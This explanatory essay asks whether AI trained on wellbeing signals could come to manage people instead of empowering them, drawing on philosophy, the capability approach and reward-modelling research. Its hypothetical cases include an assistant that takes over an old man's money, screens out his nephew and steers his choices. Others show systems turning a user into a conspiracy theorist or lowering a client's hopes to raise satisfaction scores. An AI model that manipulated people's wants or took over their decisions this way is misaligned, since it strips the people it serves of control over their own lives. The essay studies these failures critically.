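# Benevolent wardship: could AI trained on human wellbeing learn to manage people instead of empowering them?

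## What would it mean for an AI to make people its wards?

Developers train AI systems partly on signs that people are pleased or doing well, such as a thumbs-up, a satisfaction score or a survey answer. Benevolent wardship is one way this training might go wrong. The system would look after people competently and keep them content, but it would do so by making their decisions for them.

In a hypothetical case, an elderly man who lives alone asks an AI assistant to pay his bills. Within a few years it also moves his savings, keeps his diary and screens his calls. It puts off his nephew, who upsets him, and accepts the kinds of invitations that have cheered him up before. He sleeps well and would rate the assistant highly, but he no longer makes any decisions. He doesn't know which bank holds his money, and his nephew has stopped ringing. When he mentions selling the flat and moving to the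 coast, the assistant gently talks him out of it because people who make such moves often end up lonely.

This is wardship if the assistant aims at the man's good, it works by controlling his options, beliefs or wants, and he has no effective power to refuse. A system aims at someone's good, in this sense, if training has rewarded it for raising some measure of how well that person is doing and it acts to raise that measure, whether or not it has feelings or is conscious.

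"Wardship" is a legal term and is not established in AI research. Under practices dating back to an Act of 1871, Irish courts could take over the affairs of an adult they found to be of "unsound mind" and decide in that person's "best interests". For the National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026), researchers met 27 current or recent wards, though in eleven cases only the person's representative could answer. Several described asking permission to travel, have a medical procedure or spend their own money. One woman asked how she was supposed to learn if, unlike her peers, she was never allowed to make a wrong decision. A minority said wardship hardly affected their daily lives, and one man was glad it had stopped him from spending all of a lump sum. Ireland is now closing the system, but about 1,400 people were still wards in March 2026,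 according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Capacity for change* (2026).

Unlike a legal ward, the man with the assistant has no judge, no file and no hearing at which to ask for release, and he may not know that there is anything to be released from.

Wardship is close to what philosophers call paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin proposes that an act is paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person acting believes it will do them good. This defines a kind of act, whereas wardship is a standing relation. A wife who hides the sleeping pills from her depressed husband may be acting paternalistically, but she has not made him her ward. Wardship can also begin with consent, as it did with the bills, so whether someone is a ward depends on whether they can still get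 out of the arrangement.

Control also has to mean more than influence. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", which change how people encounter their choices without removing any. For example, a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, or an employer enrols staff in a pension that they can easily leave. Thaler and Sunstein argue that any arrangement of choices makes some more likely to be chosen than others, so somebody has to pick an arrangement. An assistant that keeps someone's diary can hardly avoid doing this. But some nudges are harder to refuse than a pension. Road engineers paint lane lines closer together before a sharp bend, and drivers slow down because they falsely feel that they are speeding. This is harmless on one bend, but an assistant that arranged most of a person's day this way would be controlling that person's beliefs, and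 the person could not refuse the nudges without noticing them.

### Cases that resemble wardship

Wardship is most easily confused with flattery. An assistant is sycophantic if it gives unjustified praise to please users, such as by calling a weak business plan brilliant. The praise influences the user's beliefs, but he still makes the decision and can ask somebody else. The assistant is also usually going along with what he already wanted, whereas a guardian would have overruled him. Flattery and wardship can overlap. If an assistant compliments an old man on his trusting nature whenever he thinks of checking his accounts, the flattery helps keep him a ward.

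Suppose instead that the assistant steers him to a pharmacy that pays the assistant's maker a commission. It may use the same techniques, and he may be just as unable to resist them, but the aim is someone else's profit. The remedy therefore differs, because banning the commission would end the exploitation but would not stop a system that managed him for his own sake. Real motives are often mixed, a difficulty that Dworkin also raises for paternalism. For example, a subscription business that earns more when its customers are content has both motives.

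Help that a person asked for and can cancel is not wardship. A man with a gambling problem might tell his assistant to block betting sites and ignore his protests until the next morning. This restricts his options for his own good, but he set the terms and can change them tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same distinction between good that people request or consent to and good that others thrust on them. It is harder to judge whether a person's ability to cancel is "effective". The old man's assistant may have a cancel button, but if pressing it would leave him unable to find his money or reach his friends, he cannot effectively cancel. Help can therefore turn into wardship without either side doing anything new, because leaving has become harder.

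Wardship is also narrower than the worry that humanity as a whole will gradually lose influence to AI. Firms might replace workers with AI systems, and governments might come to need citizens less for taxes or soldiers, until what ordinary people want has little effect on what happens. Unlike wardship, this loss of influence doesn't require anyone to be acting for people's good. Wardship can also begin before any of this happens, between one assistant and one person.

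### How a measure of wellbeing becomes a training target

A welfare signal is any measurement that developers take as evidence that a person is doing well and use to train a system. The common route from signal to behaviour starts with people judging outputs. They see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, or they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. No one could judge everything a system might produce, so developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict the judgements. It gives every answer a score, *r*. In the usual version developers fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

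1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. The developers then use these scores to train the system itself. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty if the system's behaviour moves too far from where it started.

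No person needs to be present during that last stage. The system learns to give answers that the reward model predicts people will judge favourably, and those judgements are only evidence of how someone is doing. Suppose the old man prefers "I have moved your appointment to Tuesday" to "Would Tuesday or Thursday suit you better?" The reward model will learn to score answers like the first one higher. The comparison does not separately record who chose the day.

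Developers can use very different measurements in this process. Momentary approval is a user's judgment of one answer or conversation, given within seconds. It is easy to collect in large amounts, but it reflects only what the user can see at the time. Reported life satisfaction is broader, typically a person's rating of their life as a whole from 0 to 10. It takes in friendships, health and money, but people report it rarely, and it is difficult to tell which of an assistant's thousands of actions changed the rating. Long-term wellbeing is how well the person's life goes over years. No instrument measures it directly, so a developer has to decide what it includes and then estimate it from later surveys, health records and similar data.

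The old man would score well on approval and probably on satisfaction. Whether he is doing well in the long run depends partly on how we first define wellbeing. If it consists of health, income and freedom from depression, we can measure it, and he may be thriving. If it includes running one's own affairs, or what some philosophers call capability (the real freedom to live in a way one has reason to value), he has already lost much of it.

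Value learning is more ambitious than scoring answers, because the AI infers from data what people want, or what is good for them, and acts on the inference. From years of diaries and phone calls, the assistant might infer that its owner hates quarrels, and so keep the nephew away. Dworkin's entry separates weak paternalists, who interfere only with bad means to a person's own ends, from strong ones, who will also overrule the ends. A value learner that works as intended looks like the weak kind. But the assistant also infers what the man's ends are, so if he objects that he wants to see his nephew, it can treat the objection as more data to weigh against the rest.

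### Older warnings about kind guardians

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Immanuel Kant imagined a government that treats its people as a father treats his children. Its subjects would have to wait passively for the ruler to judge how they ought to be happy, and would depend on his kindness for him to want them happy at all. Kant called this the "greatest conceivable despotism". His objection applies even if the ruler is kind and judges correctly. He argued that people disagree about what happiness is, so it cannot be the basis of a law they could all share. The law can instead protect each person's freedom to seek happiness in his own way, as long as he leaves others the same freedom. Kant added that nobody can sign this position away, because a contract to have only duties and no rights would abolish the signer's right to make contracts, and so void itself. On that view, the old man's consent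 years ago does not settle the matter. However, Kant was writing about states, which have coercive laws behind them, and a defender of the assistant could fairly reply that it compels no one.

In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville expected modern democracies to produce guardians where older societies had produced tyrants. An authority that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" would stand above a crowd of equal and isolated citizens, supplying their needs, arranging their pleasures and managing their main concerns. It would seldom need to compel them. It would resemble a parent, except that a parent prepares children for adulthood and this authority would keep its citizens in childhood. Tocqueville thought voting would not solve the problem, because citizens would leave their dependence only long enough to choose a master and then return to it, consoled that they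 had picked their own guardian. He did grant that an elected guardian was far better than an unaccountable one.

Tocqueville also thought that freedom matters more in small things than in great ones. He argued that occasional obedience on a large question leaves most of life unaffected, while daily control of minor affairs wears away people's habit of deciding for themselves, until they can no longer choose their rulers sensibly. He had no measurements to support this forecast about human character. This part of his argument applies most directly to an AI that manages people's calendars and screens their calls.

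In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, 1947), machines become people's guardians. Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in a small town under a Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They begin by offering a free trial. One asks Underhill, who sells an older make of robot, to sign over his property in exchange for their service. When he refuses to give up his business, it answers, "You have no choice, really." It invites him to consult his attorney, though the humanoids are already putting attorneys out of business in the capital. Another tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings. People who keep resisting eventually undergo brain surgery that makes them happy. Underhill, who has seen the result, ends by insisting desperately that he is "perfectly happy" (quoted on the Galaxy Press blog), an answer that would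 register as high wellbeing if an AI judged welfare by what people say.

The alignment researcher Alex Flint saw a similar pattern in alignment, the part of AI safety work that tries to get systems to do what people want or what is good for them. The philosopher Iason Gabriel had listed six things a system might follow: instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a rational and informed person would have, the person's interest or wellbeing, and moral values. Flint objected that all six assume people hand something over to a machine, which then acts on it, and called this the agency hand-off paradigm. On this view, schemes in which the machine keeps coming back with questions only divide the hand-off into stages. Flint's alternative was based on a parent watching a child in a sandpit. The parent takes away a shard of glass but has no plan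 for the sand, and control passes to the child as the child grows. Tocqueville found this transfer of control missing in the mild despot.

Some researchers objected that much alignment work already tries to keep people informed and in control, or to build systems that only answer questions. They are right that Flint's claim was too broad, but it still largely applies to a system whose target is wellbeing. Another replied that while the child plays, others are building armies and seizing resources, so the child will inherit nothing unless the parent fights for a share. The bluntest critic said that children reliably grow up, but we have no similar reason to expect adults ever to become fit to run the world, so a well-meaning AI would have to stay in charge. This argument for permanent wardship depends on the guardian judging people's good better than they do themselves, which nobody yet knows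 how to guarantee.

In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, the psychology researcher Miya Perry (2023) doubts that people have a finished set of values to give an AI. In Perry's account, what people call their values come from experience and circumstance, and change with their surroundings. Someone who keeps choosing harsh friends can sincerely say they want love and safety, and a machine that served those stated wants would also reinforce the damage. Perry would rather build tools that widen what people can imagine doing, and sketches a diary program for a young man called Jimmy. It asks him why he feels bad, helps him recall similar evenings and lets him find the pattern himself, without giving advice. Perry reports no trial of such a program, and if its developers trained it on Jimmy's ratings, it too would be learning from a welfare signal.

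## If managed people are content, what have they lost?

The elderly man whose assistant runs his life sleeps well, sees people who cheer him up and has no complaints. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong has to explain what he has lost without appealing to how he feels. One answer comes from the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began it in the 1970s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it further.

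### What people do and what they could do

Sen and Nussbaum distinguish functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as eating well, being married or travelling. A capability is the real opportunity to do or be it. Sen's standard example compares a person who fasts with a person who starves. The two may be equally undernourished, and a doctor who only weighed them would not learn that the one who fasts could eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) quotes Sen's description of fasting as "choosing to starve when one does have other options".

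The opportunity has to be real. A woman with the legal right to vote may be unable to vote if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no car. Owning things is not enough either, since people differ in what they can do with them. A bicycle gives mobility only to someone who can ride it and has a usable road. The old man is as rich as ever, but he doesn't know which bank holds his money, so he can't use it to buy a flat on the coast without the assistant's help.

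Freedom also depends on which options a person can combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a poor single parent who could take a job or look after her children properly, but not both. Looking at each option separately would make her seem freer than she is. Similarly, the old man can use his cancel button to dismiss the assistant, but then his bills won't be paid on time.

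Sen adds that people value some freedoms that do nothing for their own wellbeing. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice in dangerous places may end up poorer and less safe while doing what she most wants to do. Sen calls this agency freedom. Perhaps the old man promised his late sister that he would keep an eye on her son. The visits would leave him in a bad mood, but he would still want them. An assistant that screens calls by their effect on his mood would treat that wish as an error.

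### When wants shrink to fit

The old man might answer that he no longer wants to see his nephew or move to the coast. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable to define adaptive preferences, which are wants that people adjust, without noticing or choosing to, because something is out of reach. He thought such wants were a bad basis for social choices.

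Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), objects that this condemns too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks most people do well to drop ambitions of that kind. In her view, we can tell harmless adjustment from harmful adjustment only if we first say which goods people have a right to expect. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more generally, arguing that it can be rational to follow one, provided the person would endorse it on reflection.

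People can be badly deprived and still complain little. Sen cites a survey of widows and widowers near Calcutta, carried out by a public health institute in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. Of the widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, although widows there tended to be worse fed and in worse health. Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had apparently never felt angry about it. After a government programme taught them to see their situation differently, they began protesting to the local authorities. Their discontent had risen, so a survey of complaints alone would have made the programme look like a failure, but they were pleased with the changes and would not have gone back.

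A welfare signal may not show whether a person got what he wanted or stopped wanting it. Suppose we measure satisfaction as the share of a person's wants that he has fulfilled. If the old man wants ten things and has six, he scores 60 per cent. The assistant can raise this to 100 per cent either by getting him the other four or by keeping them out of reach until he stops wanting them.

The people who ran the Bengal survey had not arranged the widows' lives, and a doctor could have checked the answers against the women's health. The old man's assistant arranges his options and also learns from his ratings, so once he gets used to a restriction, it no longer shows up in the data. Elster's definition covers only part of this, because he treats wants that someone else has deliberately induced as a separate category. John Stuart Mill's account of marriage in *The Subjection of Women* is closer.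 Mill wrote that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and so used women's whole education to teach them that submission was their ideal. An assistant could have a similar effect without intending to.

### A formal test for help

The philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari turned Sen's ideas into a model of AI assistance. In London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, a person has resources *x*, personal characteristics *c* such as eyesight or the ability to read, and a society *s* around him. By using his resources in some way *f*, he reaches a bundle of functionings:

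b = f(x; s, c).

The set *Q* contains every bundle a person could reach through different choices of resources and ways of using them. It represents the person's freedom before they choose.

A second function, *v*, describes how well each bundle serves the person's own considered goals. It gives a separate score for each goal, and so makes no assumption that he can trade one off against another. His best available lives, *M*, are the bundles in *Q* that no other available bundle beats, where beating means scoring at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. London and Heidari then set two minimum conditions for any interaction with him. It must leave him at least one available life in which his basic capabilities stay above a minimum level. And for every life in *M*, it must leave him something at least as good by his own lights. If *Q′* is the set of options he has afterwards,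 the second condition is

for every b in M(Q, v), some b′ in Q′ has v(b′) ≥ v(b).

Suppose the old man has two goals, family and peace of mind, each scored from 0 to 10. A life in which his nephew visits gets 8 for family and 4 for peace of mind. A life in which the nephew stays away gets 3 and 10. Neither life is better on both goals, so both are in *M*. If the assistant turns the nephew away for good, it breaks the second condition, because no remaining life offers at least 8 for family and 4 for peace of mind. A developer who added the scores would get 12 for the life with visits and 13 for the life without them, and would conclude that the assistant had made the old man better off. A reward model that gives a single score also has to combine the goals, whether by adding them or by some other rule.

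Small steps cannot get around this test while the man's values stay the same, because if each step leaves him something at least as good as each of his best options, the whole series does too. That protection disappears if his values change along the way. After a year without visits, he may no longer count family among his goals, and then cutting off his nephew permanently would pass the test. London and Heidari treat *v* as fixed and leave changes in it to later work, so their model does not account for the adaptive preferences that motivated much of Sen's work.

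They do say when it is acceptable to overrule someone. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Alan Goldman, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but, absorbed in the conversation, jumps on a downtown train, and the other pulls him off. London and Heidari think this is justified because four things are true:

- The friend knows what the traveller would choose if he were well informed and thinking clearly.
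- The traveller is missing a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no time to tell him.
- Being dragged off a train is a smaller burden than going the wrong way.

If any one of these is false, the paternalism is unjustified. Stopping the whole train, for instance, would have been out of proportion.

The assistant's treatment of the nephew fails at least two of the conditions. The old man already knows that his nephew upsets him, so he is not missing a fact. The assistant talks to him every day, so it could tell him that the nephew rang and let him decide what to do. Its treatment of the nephew may also fail the first condition, if it has mistaken the old man's dislike of quarrels for a dislike of his nephew. Its handling of the move to the coast is less clear. Telling him that people who make such moves often end up lonely only informs him, and if he then changes his mind, nobody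 has overruled him. But if the assistant showed him only the discouraging evidence, London and Heidari would call that deception.

The third condition matters most for wardship, because an assistant that can speak to someone at any moment can almost always inform him. The exceptions either last for seconds, as when a car brakes because its driver is distracted, or follow the person's own instructions, as when software blocks scam calls because the user set it up earlier, "in a cool hour". It is hard to see how a standing arrangement for managing a competent adult could ever qualify, even if the AI judged perfectly what was good for him. The model assumes competent adults, so it does not settle what to do if the old man has dementia. For people who cannot decide, London and Heidari point to the legal standard of choosing what the person would have chosen.

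### A kind master is still a master

Suppose the assistant were more permissive. It puts every call through, tells the man where his money is and would help him move tomorrow. But it still controls his accounts and his front door, he could not run them without it, and its maker could change its behaviour overnight. He has all his options, so the capability approach seems to provide no grounds for objecting.

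The philosopher Philip Pettit would still call him unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will. The slave does as he likes only by permission, and has reason to keep his master in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination, and defines freedom as its absence. The remedy is to give the weaker party some control over the master's power, such as rules that bind the master and a way to challenge him. On this account, the gambler who has his assistant block betting sites is not its ward, because he sets the terms.

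In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen replied with the case of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house alone. In one version nobody helps her, and in another volunteers always take her wherever she wants to go. On Pettit's view she lacks freedom in both, since she depends on the volunteers' goodwill. Sen thought that this missed the large difference between being stuck at home and going out. He granted that his own approach misses the difference between relying on helpers' goodwill and having helpers who must obey, so he wanted to keep both ideas. That seems right for an AI assistant too. One that always lets the man out is clearly better than one that never does, but it could still stop letting him out after its next update.

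Other critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that a power nobody is likely to use hardly reduces anyone's freedom. If they are right, the threat from the permissive assistant depends on how likely it or its maker is to start interfering. London and Heidari contrast domination with help that supports a person's own life plan, so they would probably not call it domination if a guardian used its power only to give such help.

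### The case that he has lost nothing

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so on their view the old man is doing fine. They can also point out that Sen's and Nussbaum's most persuasive examples involve people who were hungry or ill. The widows' case shows that asking people how they feel is a poor way to learn about their health, which a better survey could fix, but it doesn't show that a healthy, well-fed and cheerful man is badly off because someone else keeps his diary.

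The usual answer comes from Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a tank where scientists could stimulate a person's brain to give him any experience he liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and he would not know it was unreal. Most people say they would not plug in. Nozick concluded that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and that only feeling as if we do and are is not enough.

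Hedonists reply that people may refuse to plug in because they distrust the machine or dislike change, and that their refusal does not prove life inside would be worse. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the role of dislike of change by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose whether to leave. Close to half chose to stay when told nothing about their real life, and most did when told they were really in prison. Attachment to a familiar life therefore seems to explain a good part of why people refuse to plug in. It would also help explain why someone might not want to give up an assistant, so the old man's reluctance to cancel is weak evidence that the managed life is better for him.

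The old man's friends and dinners are real, unlike those of someone in Nozick's tank. But he is wrong about why his nephew stopped ringing, which probably matters to him, and Nozick's argument applies more to that than to the rest of his life. A hedonist might even agree that he should learn to find his own bank account, because the assistant could fail and leave him helpless, but that reason only supports having a backup.

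According to a second family of theories, life goes well when people get what they want. The simplest version runs into the problem of shrinking wants, so most defenders count only the wants a person would have if he were informed and reasoning properly. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed discarding wants that rest on mistakes, including wants exaggerated by early hardship. His example was a rich man who grew up fatherless in the Depression and still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread. Nussbaum asks how Brandt could know that this desire to save was excessive without already having a view about how people should live. An assistant that corrected the old man's wants in this way would face the same question, because it could not classify moving to the coast as a mistake without its own opinion on how much loneliness a sea view is worth.

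Others accept that people would lose control and think they should, like the critic of Alex Flint who doubted that adults would ever be fit to run the world. They can also argue that nobody fully controls their own life now, since laws forbid some choices and courts can find a person unable to manage their affairs. If institutions already restrict people for their own good, a wiser guardian could do so more gently and leave them more freedom than governments do. This is a serious argument, but it compares real people with an ideal machine. People would have to build the guardian and decide when to trust it, so anyone who doubts their judgement should doubt those decisions too. Mill would add that people's abilities develop only through use, so a guardian that decided everything would help create the incompetence used to justify it.

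### Who decides what people should be able to do?

The capability approach can itself look paternalistic. Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities that she thinks every constitution should guarantee. They include being able to stay alive and healthy, play, form ties with other people, plan one's own life and have some control over one's surroundings. She admits that many women have not wanted some of these things. A contented ward could fairly ask why a philosopher's list should count for more than his own opinion.

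Her main answer is that the list guarantees capabilities and lets people decide whether to use them. Someone with enough food may fast, and a man who can manage his money may hire somebody to do it. She also keeps the list abstract and open to revision, and leaves the details to local people. She takes account of what people want, too. It matters to her that the women of Andhra Pradesh, having tried both lives, would not choose the old one.

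Sen has always refused to endorse a fixed list of capabilities, and wants the people concerned to choose them through public discussion. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns has criticized Nussbaum's list for leaving too little room for democratic deliberation. *Capabilitarianism* (Robeyns, 2016) separates the capability approach from any one theory built on it. Robeyns thinks the approach needs only two of the five principles Nussbaum attributes to it: treating each person as an end, and accepting that people value many different things. A person can therefore reject Nussbaum's list and still think the old man has lost something. But a vote on the list would not fully protect him, since a majority could choose capabilities he does not care about. The option to leave a capability unused protects him better, and wardship takes that option away.

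### The dispute among AI companies

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies argued in public about how much control people should give AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters say that once self-driving cars are shown to be safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less, if at all. By the same reasoning, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can protect people from harm better than any person could.

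Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

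Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said people should not give up legitimate government or the power to decide for themselves in exchange for efficiency or security. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning while they built much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

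In principle the two sides are close. When Amodei says that people should sometimes stay in charge even if they decide worse, he treats self-government as valuable in itself, much as Kant did. Driving is a good example of what he is willing to hand over, because a self-driving car would restore a freedom the old man might lose to failing eyesight. A ban on human driving, like the one the humanoids want in Jack Williamson's story, would take freedom away. But it is harder to hand over tasks without handing over government than Amodei suggests. The old man handed over only tasks, beginning with his bills, and by the end the assistant was governing him.

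The writer Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a way to avoid this on a larger scale. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most of their leaders know people do not want a handover. He argues that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

### Can anyone measure freedom?

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* declared that AI should "maximize human empowerment". Maximizing something requires a way to tell when there is more of it, and for freedom that is surprisingly difficult. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu showed why in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They looked for a consistent way to rank menus of options by how much freedom each gives, and began with three rules:

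- All menus with only one option give the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu with two options gives more freedom than a menu with just one of the two.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them gives more freedom.

Each rule sounds reasonable. Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking obeys all three, and it simply counts the options:

A gives at least as much freedom as B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|.

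Menus with two options illustrate this. By the first rule, {a} ties with {c}, so by the third rule, adding *b* to both makes {a, b} tie with {b, c}. Likewise, {b} ties with {d}, and adding *c* to both makes {b, c} tie with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, whatever the four options are. By the second rule, larger menus then rank above smaller ones.

By this measure, an assistant that turned away the nephew but offered the old man forty kinds of tea could claim to have made him freer. Sen objected that a choice among three dreadful options cannot give as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones, and that we cannot judge how free people are without asking what they value. He therefore rejected even the first rule. Neither someone who must walk home nor someone who must hop home on one leg has a choice, but the first is surely freer. Pattanaik and Xu also doubted the third rule,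 because it ignores how similar options are. Adding a red car increases a traveller's freedom less when the only other option is a blue car than when it is a train.

The obvious repair is to weight options by how much the person values them. London and Heidari do something similar when they judge *Q* through *v* and decline to measure its size. But if the old man has stopped wanting to see his nephew, this weighting implies that he loses no freedom when the visits end. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested counting the options that a reasonable person might choose, whether or not this particular person wants them. The visits would then count again, but somebody would have to decide which wants are reasonable. The same is true of any machine-usable measure of human power built on this idea. If the assistant's maker decides, the old man's measured freedom depends on what a company thinks a sensible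 old man might want.

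## Why would maximizing a welfare signal lead a system to manage people?

The old man's assistant took over his life without anyone telling it to. Its developers wanted satisfied users, so they trained it on signs of satisfaction. This training can produce a guardian only if managing people sometimes scores higher than helping them do what they want.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could happen. Most training methods treat a person's wants as a fixed scoring rule for the system to satisfy. The paper drops that assumption, because wants change, and an assistant that talks to someone every day can help change them.

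### A model in which wants can change

Researchers usually model a machine that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. This model consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the machine can take, a rule giving the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each move between states. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible.

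Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she judges the machine's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so she may score the same action differently at different times. The transition rule now covers the person as well as the world:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

This is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to cognitive state θₜ₊₁, given their states at step t and the system's action aₜ.

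When a system learns from ratings or clicks, the person as she is at each step does the scoring. Training then rewards the total

Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), added up from t = 0 to t = H − 1,

where H is the horizon, or how far into the future training counts the reward that follows from an action. This total can rise because the world moves to a state she likes better. It can also rise because she moves to a cognitive state in which she gives higher scores, and the sum makes no distinction between the two.

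In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob naturally dislikes such content. He scores being shown it at −100 and being left alone at 10. But one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over H steps, the totals are

do nothing: 10H

influence Bob every time: −100 + 100(H − 1).

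Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and influence scores 0. Over three, influence scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step. So over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. At the start, he would have asked the system never to do this, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist.

The paper also describes a case that looks more like care. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Its training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than nagging them to eat well. So it soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her satisfaction is real, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

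### Holding people to what they wanted first

If the system learns what someone wants at the start and scores everything by that, every R_θₜ in the total becomes R_θ₀, and the system gains nothing by making her easier to please. But Carroll and colleagues show that it can then gain by keeping her wants from changing, a problem they call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his wants, the best policy is to feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely, and to convert him again if he drifts back to his natural state by chance. Asking Bob again later may not solve this, because by then he will sincerely ask for more.

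Lock-in can also involve taking away options. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person can put onions in the pot or deliver finished dishes, and doing either job makes her like it more. Suppose she starts out caring only about deliveries, but is about to carry an onion back from across the kitchen because it is on her way. She might discover that she likes the job, so a robot that maximized her original wants would block her from picking up the onion. The old man's assistant could keep his nephew away for the same reason, years after the old man would have forgiven him.

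A fixed target also does not reliably stop a system from changing people. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. A system that maximizes the fulfillment of this ambition pushes him into poetry. When he finds that he hates it, the system keeps encouraging him because it counts only his earlier self's opinion.

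In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) modeled a recommender that always shows people what they like best, and found that it can pull their tastes towards the nearest item on offer. They suggested rewarding the recommender instead for how closely a person's present tastes match her original ones. This would protect her from the recommender, but it would also count any new tastes she develops as a failure.

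Current models sometimes behave as though a user's preferences were fixed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on long histories in which life events changed a user's preferences. All 25 were less accurate about changed preferences than unchanged ones, and when wrong they tended to pick the outdated preference. This shows that the models fail to track changes in preferences, but not that training rewarded them for keeping users the same.

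### Handling, teaching or lowering hopes

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. A woman hires an AI assistant to help with her money. She hopes to buy a house. Each month she rates her satisfaction with her finances from 0 to 10, and training rewards the assistant for the total. It can choose one of three approaches and has to stick to it:

- It can handle everything for her. She has no chores and no unpaid bills, and scores 7 every month.
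- It can teach her to do it herself. She finds this tedious and makes mistakes, so she scores 4 for three months. After that she manages well and scores 8.
- It can lower her hopes. It persuades her that she will never own a house, and she scores 3 that month. From then on an ordinary month no longer disappoints her, and she scores 9.

After H months, handling has earned 7H and lowering her hopes has earned 9H − 6. Teaching has earned 4H through month three and 8H − 12 after that.

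| Months counted | Handling | Teaching | Lowering hopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| 6 | 42 | 36 | 48 |
| 12 | 84 | 84 | 102 |
| 24 | 168 | 180 | 210 |

Handling leads until month 3, when lowering her hopes ties with it. Lowering her hopes leads from then on. Teaching passes handling only after month 12, and it beats lowering her hopes only in the first month, when handling is ahead of both.

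A developer who noticed that the assistant was doing everything for the client might decide that its training was too short-sighted. But extending the horizon from one month to two years would produce an assistant that talked her out of wanting a house instead of teaching her. The same thing happens with the many training methods that have no sharp cut-off and instead give each month's score a fixed fraction of the previous month's weight. Lowering her hopes scores higher than doing everything for her once that fraction exceeds about 0.67. Teaching her needs a fraction of about 0.91 to score higher than doing everything for her, and even then lowering her hopes scores higher still.

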